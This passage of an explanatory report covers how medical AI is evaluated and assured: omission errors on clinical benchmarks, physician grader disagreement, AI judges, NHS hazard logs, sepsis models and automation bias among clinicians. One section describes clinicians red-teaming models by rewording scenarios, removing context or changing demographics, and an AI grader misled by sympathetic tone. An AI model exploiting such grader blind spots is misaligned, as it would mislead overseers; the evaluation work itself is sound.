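| Hold the dose, refer her, explain the emergency symptoms | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hold the dose only | 100% | 73% | 84% |
| Refer her and explain the emergency symptoms, with no mention of the next dose | 100% | 27% | 43% |
| Give the dose after preventive medicines | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The answer that scores 43% contains nothing wrong, but it loses most of its marks because it never mentions the next dose, so the clinic might give it. A grader needs the specialists' ratings to know that this omission is much worse than forgetting to list the emergency symptoms. Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the models stayed stable around those values, so the weights don't mean that doctors consider a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one.

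### What the models left out

The main results cover 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every system did worse on the altered versions of the cases, even though the right advice was the same.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing. This advice had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's. The best model's advice had that potential in fewer than a tenth as many cases, and the worst model's in about two-thirds as many.

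These percentages reflect what could go wrong if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, not how often patients were actually injured. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. The cases also came from outpatient consultations about puzzling problems that were seldom urgent, so the figures may not apply to hospital wards or simple questions.

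Most of the severe errors were omissions, which ordinary knowledge tests are bad at finding. A typical exam question describes a patient, asks for the best next step and lists possible answers, so the candidate only has to recognise the right one. Whoever wrote the question has also done part of the doctor's job by deciding which facts matter and what to ask. A model could pick "stop the drug" from a list of five and still fail to mention it when a doctor asks an open question.

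Current models have also become too good for many of these tests. *InclusionMed* (2026) collected 388 candidate medical benchmarks and reran eight of them on eight current models. It dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the scores were so close to the ceiling.

Omissions also dominated in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with a different design. It gave 11 models 2,500 open-ended cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as communicating clearly or including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of the criteria about a case's specific medical content. In one case, a patient on immunotherapy probably had lung inflammation caused by the treatment, and all 11 models left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the drug's side effects. These answers would have scored much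 higher if only the general criteria had counted.

### What clinicians found by trying to break the models

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the failure. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians with experience in AI safety write 1,500 scenarios, and tested 11 models on a random 690 of them. The scenarios covered nine areas, including medical errors, privacy and bias. The team could make a scenario harder by rewording it, removing context, inserting conflicting details or changing the patient's demographic group.

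GPT-5 first graded the answers on seven dimensions. People then checked 760 of them, about 10% of the total, including all answers to high-risk scenarios, all answers with disagreements in the automated scoring, and a random sample of routine answers. Most of their corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. The automated grader tended to score answers too highly when a sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step. It also sometimes missed cases in which a model changed its advice without a medical reason after the patient's demographic details changed.

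Average scores also hid individual failures, which matter more to a patient than the average. The models averaged between 0.791 and 0.984 out of 1, but several scored zero on at least one scenario, including Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 0.973.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence for the value of clinicians. Feier and colleagues report that clinicians changed a substantial fraction of the scores they reviewed, but give no number. The reviewed answers included all the high-risk ones, so they can't be used to estimate the automated grader's overall error rate. GPT-5 was the grader and also one of the systems tested, and it ranked second. All nine authors work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells AI software for health care. Even so, other doctors can easily check the mistakes the study describes, which match the omissions that the NOHARM raters considered most dangerous.

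### When doctors disagree about an answer

Any test that relies on doctors' judgement has a problem if the doctors disagree. HealthBench's 5,000 conversations provide the best evidence on how often they do, because physicians graded the same answers independently. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion, such as whether the reply clearly advises emergency care.

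Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that differences in how strictly the physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the yes-or-no labels. Seven physicians graded unusually, but removing their votes changed the overall rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation, since some are harder to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

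That last figure describes variation in the labels, not the share of disagreement that nobody can explain. Some of the variation exists because some answers meet a criterion and others don't, and the doctors agree about which. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this harmless part is somewhat over a quarter of the remainder. The rest comes from doctors reading the same answer against the same criterion and reaching different verdicts. Medical specialty and the wording of the criterion did little to predict when this would happen.

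Missing information did help to predict disagreement between graders. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain.

Surprisingly, doctors grading AI answers disagree more when facts about the patient are missing than when medical science has no settled answer. One plausible explanation is that doctors often know when the evidence is uncertain and agree that a good answer should say so, but when facts about the patient are missing, each doctor has to imagine them. For example, one grader who reads about a tight chest after dinner might picture a smoker with diabetes, while another pictures someone who ate too much.

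Test writers can therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, as the NOHARM team did. The gain would probably be modest, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Supplying the facts also makes the test less realistic, because real patients leave things out. A chatbot that does well on complete cases may still fail to ask the woman with chest pain about her medicines.

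About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed, the data don't show whose grade was unusual. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the apparent disagreement could come from individual physicians being inconsistent. This inconsistency can be large in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

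### Why NOHARM's doctors seem to agree so much more

Wu and colleagues report that the raters on their NOHARM panel agreed on 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions. HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement measures something different, so the two figures don't show that the NOHARM panel was more reliable.

NOHARM counted three ratings as agreement if they fell within a three-point range. If three specialists rate an urgent referral 7, 8 and 9, they all think the patient should have it, so NOHARM counts this as agreement, even though one thinks omitting it would do mild harm and another thinks the harm would be severe. HealthBench allowed only "met" or "not met", so two doctors with almost the same opinion of an answer count as disagreeing completely if one thinks it just meets the criterion and the other thinks it just misses.

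The doctors in the two studies also judged different things. NOHARM's raters assessed a short, specific action, such as starting a named antibiotic, for a patient whose case other specialists had already checked and clarified. HealthBench's graders had to interpret a chatbot's free text and decide whether it was good enough.

NOHARM does contain a closer equivalent to that task. To check the automated grader, three physicians read models' answers and labelled whether each one included the listed actions. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.784, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good but well short of perfect, even though they only had to judge whether an action was in the text.

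Doctors' judgments are therefore a fairly reliable standard for which actions a well-described patient needs, but a less reliable one for exactly how harmful an omission is or whether a borderline answer passes. NOHARM accounts for this by counting an error as severe only when all three raters agreed, though this leaves out some errors that one or two specialists considered severe.

### Doctors' own answers often fail the test

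Doctors' criteria also describe answers that doctors themselves rarely give. To set a threshold for *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. The answers met 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30.

OpenAI got a similar result with HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench that uses questions from clinicians. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. Physicians answered the questions in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access, but scored only 43.7 out of 100, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, scored 59.0.

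Doctors may leave out important things, as people in every profession do. Or the criteria may reward thoroughness that a doctor would consider unnecessary. A cardiologist who writes to a colleague sensibly leaves out what the colleague already knows, but a grader with a list of 30 criteria could count 20 omissions. The Chinese result also comes from a pool of physicians who were mostly still in training.

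Brevity probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In another comparison, OpenAI had a separate panel of physicians review 3,500 responses, some by physicians and some by models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it considered, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer someone to care. Although physicians did the rating, OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product, so an outside replication would be useful.

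A doctor can help test a model without being able to outperform it, because noticing that a reply leaves out advice to call an ambulance is easier than writing a complete reply to every question. This advantage may shrink as models improve, because the remaining omissions will be ones that reviewers are also likely to miss.

### Can a model do the grading?

Doctors can't grade every answer in a large test. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) needed more than 10,000 evaluations to compare ten models on patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Having a panel of two specialists review a case cost about $40, so the panels reviewed 300 cases and a "jury" of three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did most of the scoring.

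The researchers compared the jury's scores with the specialists' scores, and did the same for a second human panel that rescored 30 of the cases. The jury's rankings matched the original specialists' more closely than the second panel's did. The rank correlation with the specialists on patient safety was 0.52 for the jury and 0.29 for the second panel, and on the quality of clinical reasoning it was 0.66 and 0.31. By weighted kappa, which also accounts for how far apart the scores are, the two were nearly equal on safety, at 0.33 and 0.32.

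The small sample of thirty cases weakens this evidence against human graders. The second panel also saw only the reference diagnosis and reasoning beside the model's output, with no information about the patients. The jury had no patient information either, so the comparison was reasonably fair, but it covered a simplified task that doctors don't do in ordinary work. The jury was also about one point stricter than the specialists on a five-point scale, and the researchers had to use the human scores to correct for this.

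Bassett and colleagues also checked the specialists' own diagnoses. They took 20 cases in which the specialists and the models disagreed most, and asked the most senior panels to decide. They report that these panels favoured the models' combined diagnoses over the original specialists'. The panels could see both diagnoses, and 20 extreme cases can't give an overall error rate, but models are evidently sometimes right when they disagree with the experts' reference answer.

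In NOHARM, the automated grader agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.804, slightly above the physicians' agreement with one another. Zheng and colleagues found a similar result with a small model trained on physicians' grading decisions, which they tested on answers from models not included in its training data. Its agreement with two groups of physicians averaged 0.826, where 1 is a perfect match, while the groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772. GPT-5.1, without that training, averaged 0.759 and was much stricter. It judged 36.9% of criteria met, while the physician groups judged 51.0% and 54.3% met.

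Other studies are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It also cites a comparison in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that AI judges' agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies. In one study it covers, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a developer could make the judge look better by reporting only the first figure.

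These results are easier to reconcile given what each grader had to assess. NOHARM's grader only checked whether an answer contained certain actions, because specialists had already decided how much each action mattered. In the study by Feier and colleagues, GPT-5 scored broad qualities and had to detect, without being prompted, that a kind reply lacked an urgent instruction. A model can probably do much of the checking once doctors have listed precisely what to look for. Doctors are still needed to write that list and to read a sample of the answers for problems the list omits.

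### Scores also depend on engineering choices

A company can change a model's score without changing the model or the doctors' criteria. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, ran their own medical AI system on HealthBench Professional. In 22% of the cases, the clinician follows up on an earlier answer, for example by asking for a table after an explanation of a diet. A standard testing program gave the system only the last message, so the system had to make a table without knowing the subject. Supplying the whole conversation raised the score by five to six percentage points. Replacing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader raised the score of a later version of the system from 62.7 to 65.9.

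These shifts are about as large as the gap between some competing products. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for the company that makes the system, and its 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians could be due to chance. Their finding about the missing messages is useful regardless of who employs them. A physician who wrote excellent criteria for those conversations would have had no reason to suspect that the software was discarding half of each one.

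### Testing a product with the people who helped to make it

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) credits the company's network of physicians with shaping the health section of ChatGPT, including how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. It also says the company evaluates the underlying model with HealthBench, which physicians from the network helped create. A company spokesperson told Becker's that many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health had also taken part in HealthBench (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*).

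Using the same physicians to give feedback on a product and to write the criteria for testing it limits what a high score can show, though the practice isn't improper and a company has good reason to keep good advisers. Suppose the physicians in the network were, on average, a little too relaxed about chest tightness after a meal. Their feedback would make the product treat the symptom less seriously, and their criteria would raise its score for doing so. People inside the network would find the mistake hard to see.

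The low figure for differences between individual physicians in HealthBench shows that the graders were about equally strict. But OpenAI recruited all of them, so the figure can't show whether the whole group differs from other doctors. Comparing them with physicians someone else chose would help. Zheng and colleagues did something like this by having two separate groups, one mostly junior and one mostly senior, grade the same answers. However, both groups worked on a benchmark from Alibaba, which also makes some of the models it tested.

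OpenAI also built HealthBench Professional and tested its own models on it, which Becker's, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, describes as a methodological conflict. The company deliberately included more of the conversations that were difficult for its own recent models, which puts them at a disadvantage. About a third of the examples come from physicians trying to make the models fail, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced by Wizwand. But OpenAI still chose the doctors, the cases and the grader.

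University researchers also have ties to developers. NOHARM's first author is a paid consultant to Google DeepMind and Meta, two of its senior authors consult for Google as visiting researchers, and its automated grader runs on Google's Gemini. Wu and colleagues reran the grading with a Claude model and found that OpenAI's models still performed best among the general-purpose ones, so there is no sign that the grader favoured Google. They also kept 70% of the cases private. To see what cheating would look like, they trained two models on the public cases. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern.

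Private cases and outside graders protect a test from its makers' interests, but it can still go out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 papers and found that the average age of the newest model in a study grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months by mid-2026. Of the papers that dealt with whether benchmarks measure the right thing, only 0.7% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. So there is very little evidence yet that a model with a better score does more good for patients.

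A benchmark lets researchers reuse doctors' judgement on each new model, which is much faster than convening a new panel, but it is useful only while its scores distinguish between models. The *InclusionMed* collaboration dropped HealthBench in a 2026 audit because its scores no longer did this well enough. The collaboration kept HealthBench Professional, which consists of questions from clinicians. On that benchmark, the ten leading models had a median score of 69.1 on communicating with patients but only 48.8 on safety and ethics, where individual models scored between 21.0 and 62.5. After the audit, the collaboration's collection had no benchmark designed mainly to test how well AI helps patients and the public.

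## What has clinical safety practice given to AI assurance?

A hospital needs more than a good benchmark score before it uses a model. Someone also has to work out which errors could hurt its patients, what would stop those errors, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AI assurance is the work of producing evidence on such questions. England has had formal rules for doing this with health software since 2009, and they put a clinician in charge.

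### England's clinical safety officers

Two NHS standards set out who is responsible for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use it. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician who is trained in clinical risk management and currently registered with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council or the Nursing and Midwifery Council. The post is therefore open to nurses as well as doctors.

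The officer runs or oversees workshops in which participants go through the product's functions and ask what would happen to a patient if each one failed. Every danger they find goes into the hazard log, along with its likely effect, the measures against it and a final risk rating. In the safety case, the maker then uses the log and other evidence to argue that the product is safe enough to release. The maker passes these documents to the buyer, who repeats the exercise for its own setting. A prescribing tool that is safe in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every order might be unsafe in a clinic without one.

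Medicine borrowed most of these techniques. Engineers developed failure analysis and safety cases for industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and would find an NHS hazard log familiar. The English standards added a rule that the person in charge must be a clinician who can judge how badly a failure would hurt someone and who answers to a professional regulator.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England calls them mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies currently only have to "have regard" to them. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance from both health bodies and software suppliers. From 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England held a public consultation on revising the standards. It asked whether guidance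 on the standards should extend to AI, whether experienced people without a professional registration should be able to become safety officers, and whether to keep the safety officer post, which gives clinicians their authority in the system.

### One entry in a hazard log

An ambient scribe is an AI note-taker that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations that adopt one to develop a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. The guidance, as Pulse quotes it, lists hazards such as "missing critical information, incorrect information or context, or delayed outputs". These categories are too broad to act on, so each log entry has to describe a particular failure.

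Suppose a patient tells her GP that she has no penicillin allergy, but the draft note lists one. An entry for this hazard might look like the one below. The ratings are invented, but the scales and scoring come from the risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which combines five grades of likelihood with five of consequence to give a score from 1 to 5.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The record shows a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have |
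| Cause | The software drops "no", either by mishearing it or when summarising |
| Effect | A later prescriber avoids penicillin and chooses an antibiotic that works less well or has worse side effects |
| Severity | Considerable (serious but temporary harm to one patient) |
| Likelihood without controls | Medium ("possible") |
| Initial risk | 3 |
| Controls | The GP checks the draft; the software highlights every allergy statement and asks the GP to confirm it |
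| Likelihood with controls | Low (could occur, but usually won't) |
| Remaining risk | 2 |

The controls make the mistake rarer but no less harmful when it happens, so the severity stays the same and the score falls only because the likelihood does.

The opposite mistake, in which the software loses a real allergy, needs its own entry. The next dose of penicillin could kill the patient, which would raise the severity to "major". Without controls, this hazard also scores 3, because the matrix gives both severities the same score at medium likelihood. But it still scores 3 when the same controls reduce the likelihood to "low". To bring the score down to 2, the team would have to make the error very unlikely, perhaps by having the software compare each new note with the allergies already on file.

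A clinician is best suited to fill in the effect and the severity. Most people would see why leaving an allergy out of a note is dangerous, but fewer would recognize a falsely recorded allergy as a hazard. An engineer is better placed to explain why the software loses short words and to build the highlighting. The likelihood is the weakest part of the entry, because "possible" could mean one note in fifty or one in fifty thousand, and neither of them knows the rate until someone compares a large number of drafts with recordings.

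The controls also depend on clinicians catching the scribe's errors. NHS England guidance from April 2026 requires clinicians to check and correct a scribe's output before it enters the record, and they remain fully responsible for its accuracy, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). The remaining risk is therefore acceptable only if GPs notice errors as small as a missing two-letter word, even at the end of a long surgery.

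Even trained people fill in these logs differently. Safehand, a consultancy that teaches more than 25 courses a year on the standards, writes in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) that the columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" cause much confusion. In the example, one team might treat the GP's check as an existing control and enter an initial risk of 2, while another might ignore it and enter 3. A buyer comparing the two logs could conclude that one product was safer. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs for scribes during 2026 and 2027, which should help.

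### Teaching a sepsis model what to avoid

A hazard log usually leads to a warning, a check or a change in how people work. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used hazards identified by clinicians to change the model itself. They studied the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis, in which a severe infection makes organs fail. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are hard to judge. Researchers at Imperial College London had trained the system on the records of past intensive care patients by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The system gained points if a patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost points if the patient had died, but it was not penalised directly for recommending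 a dangerous dose.

Safety engineers at the University of York supplied AMLAS, a method that pairs each danger to patients with a requirement engineers can test on the model. Over several rounds, expert clinicians then defined four dangerous decisions, which involved giving too much or too little of each treatment. The researchers counted how often the clinicians in the records had made these decisions.

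| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and probably too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

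The researchers retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each of these decisions. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the model's behaviour. Across 984,269 decision points, the clinicians made at least one of the four dangerous decisions 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times.

Festor and colleagues describe the result as a 12% reduction compared with human clinicians. The original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction. The safety work removed 1,150 dangerous recommendations, or 5.7% of those the original model made. The researchers counted dangerous recommendations in the same records they had used for training, so the improvement could be smaller at another hospital. On the project's own estimate of treatment quality, the retrained model scored 90 and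 the original 99.5, while the clinicians scored about 0. Some fall was inevitable because the new scoring included penalties. All these figures were calculated from old records, and no patient in the study received a dose that the AI chose.

The retrained model still recommended a dangerous decision in 1.9% of cases. Programmers could have blocked those doses, but some of the doses may have been right. After one kind of bleeding around the brain, for example, doctors may deliberately keep a patient's blood pressure unusually high. The high rates in the table also raise doubts about how unsafe decisions were defined. If a rule classes more than half of experienced clinicians' decisions as unsafe, either their care was poor or the rule is too simple. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians more often left very low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less sick, and suggest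 that these clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. The records probably also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment.

The project needed clinicians who treat sepsis to define the four hazards before the engineers counted anything, and those clinicians could explain afterwards why some of the counts were misleading. The engineers supplied the method, did the counting and retrained the system, without which the project would have produced only a list of hazards. The roles overlapped somewhat, because Matthieu Komorowski, one of the two researchers who provided the clinical expertise, also helped to lead the data analysis. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* says the approach would work for any system of this type, as long as researchers can define the behaviour they don't want.

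### The Epic sepsis alert

A sepsis model already in use at hundreds of hospitals is a less encouraging example. Epic, whose electronic records held 42% of the US market for acute hospitals in 2024, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis and alert staff when the score was high. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's records, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients.

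Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It still set off alerts in 18% of all stays. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

The study put the model's "area under the curve" at 0.63. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. (The NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US government institute that supported the research, turns 0.63 into "63% effective", which is a different claim.)

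Much of the gap came from the medical question of what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Antibiotics are a good predictor statistically, but a doctor would see that someone has already suspected an infection and started treating it, so the alert adds little. In a later study, Michigan researchers found that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they used earlier data, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports.

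Epic disputed the 2021 study, arguing that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians otherwise missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital would have to weigh that benefit against thousands of false alarms. In 2022, Epic replaced the model with one that uses the international consensus definition of sepsis. The company said it began this work in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The study came out that June, so it can't have prompted the overhaul, though it may have influenced the outcome.

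*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version scored higher, between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but false alarms remained common. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

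In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model. Clinicians and data scientists had found the fault and published it in a leading journal, and Epic had built a better version, but none of them could make hospitals switch.

### What a hospital committee can catch

Many US hospitals have set up committees to decide which AI tools to use, whose members usually include doctors, nurses, data specialists and managers. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on how to do this. Its recommendations include a formal governance structure, checks for risk and bias, continued monitoring after a tool goes live, and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance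 is voluntary, so its effect depends on how much work each hospital is willing and able to do.

Whether such review catches faults seems to depend on whether anyone tests the tool on local data, though the evidence is mostly indirect. A committee that relies on the seller's figures will probably overestimate how well the tool works. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, in which average performance was consistently below what the company had reported. Epic replied that most of those tests were of its first-generation models, and that it also advises customers to validate the tools locally.

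Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the new sepsis model silently before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran from March to August 2024. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, but the scores were hidden from staff so that a bad prediction couldn't affect anyone's care. At one possible setting, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

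The hospitals also found that the result depended on the definition of sepsis. In the same 198,494 encounters, the model's area under the curve was 0.94 with the hospital quality reporting definition, 0.89 with the common research definition, and 0.85 with the public health surveillance definition. When the team counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the figure for the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A committee would need clinical expertise to ask for that comparison and data specialists to carry it out.

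A silent test of this kind is probably the most useful thing a hospital can do before buying a prediction tool, but it takes substantial resources. Mass General Brigham had its own digital health team and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. A small rural hospital has neither the staff nor the patients for that. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without checking them internally.

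### When the sign-off becomes paperwork

England's rules avoid one weakness of the American approach by requiring a named person to approve the safety case, but they don't guarantee that this person has examined the product closely. In *The Clinical Safety Officer*, the consultancy Safehand argues that the officer should help to build the hazard log and the evidence, and not just sign what a colleague has drafted. Some officers probably don't do this, since Safehand saw a need to argue for it.

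Organisations can also hire an officer from outside. Safehand's *What is a Clinical Safety Officer?* says the firm represents more than 160 manufacturers and health organisations. An outside specialist may know the standards much better than a GP who took a short course, and will have seen the same hazards at other clients. But they don't work in the clinic, and may not know, for example, that its locum doctors never read the allergy list. Outsourcing still meets the standards' requirement for a registered clinician, but it loses some of the local knowledge that was one reason for the requirement.

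Many products seem to get no proper sign-off. A slide in Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* cites research finding that, in a typical NHS trust, three out of four digital tools that influence patient care don't demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. Paperwork alone doesn't show whether a tool is safe, but a trust that can't produce a hazard log for a tool has little evidence that anyone looked for hazards. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025. Participants consistently found current enforcement inadequate and wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, because they thought a voluntary system would be too weak.

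Lack of time probably explains some of this. The 2026 consultation includes a question about what clinical safety officers need most, and the answer options include protected time for safety work and access to technical specialists. If a hospital gives a nurse the title on top of a full clinical job, the nurse is more likely to sign off on a system than to investigate it.

### Software that keeps changing

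These methods developed when software changed slowly. A company designed, built and delivered a product, and the safety officer assessed the finished version. NHS England acknowledges that developers now release small changes continuously, and that AI brings new kinds of risk which the current standards don't adequately address.

Suppose a team checks 10,000 of the note-taker's drafts, finds that it almost never loses a "no", and rates the likelihood of that error as low. The following month, the supplier replaces the language model behind the product. The screen and hazard log look the same, but the error rate that justified the rating was measured on the old model. The safety officer would need to know about the change and repeat the count. The supplier could automate much of that work by running every new version on a set of recorded consultations before release. Clinicians would choose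 which phrases to test, based on where a small error would do the most harm.

The new sepsis model shows a related problem, because each hospital trains it on its own patients. The score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its nurses far too many alerts. The maker's safety case can't show that the version at a particular hospital works, though it can describe how the model should be trained and tested. DCB0160's requirement for a local assessment therefore makes even more sense for AI than for older software.

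General-purpose models are harder still. A hazard workshop goes through a product's functions, and an AI scribe has few enough to discuss in an afternoon. A chatbot will respond to nearly anything, so its hazards depend on what people ask. A team could still write an entry for the woman with chest pain on a Saturday evening, with "the reply omits the advice to call an ambulance" as the hazard and a test on hundreds of similar messages as part of the evidence. But when she uses the chatbot at home, no hospital or practice has deployed it for her, so there is no local safety officer to write that entry.

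## Can a doctor who checks AI output catch its mistakes?

Both controls in the hazard log for the AI note-taker relied on a GP noticing one wrong line in a draft. Medical bodies want a similar check on most clinical AI and call this keeping a human in the loop. This check protects patients only if the reviewer can tell good output from bad. Researchers have tested whether doctors can, most simply by putting errors into an AI's advice and seeing how the doctors respond.

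### When the advice is wrong

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult sound recommendations, while the other half could consult a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so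 the averages presumably include some physicians who never looked at the flawed advice.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether the misled doctors would have done better alone. The advice was also wrong in half the cases, which makes it less reliable than the tools doctors normally use, and a doctor who spotted one error may have become suspicious of the rest.

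An AI's good track record can make its wrong suggestions more dangerous. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

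Other studies report much smaller effects, partly because they divide by all readings rather than only those in which the AI was wrong. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI output led pathologists into error in only 0.2% of 5,264 readings. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those readings, and 12 of the 120 (10%) met the definition of harm, meaning that the wrong output turned a correct reading into an incorrect one. The pathologists still did far better than the radiologists.

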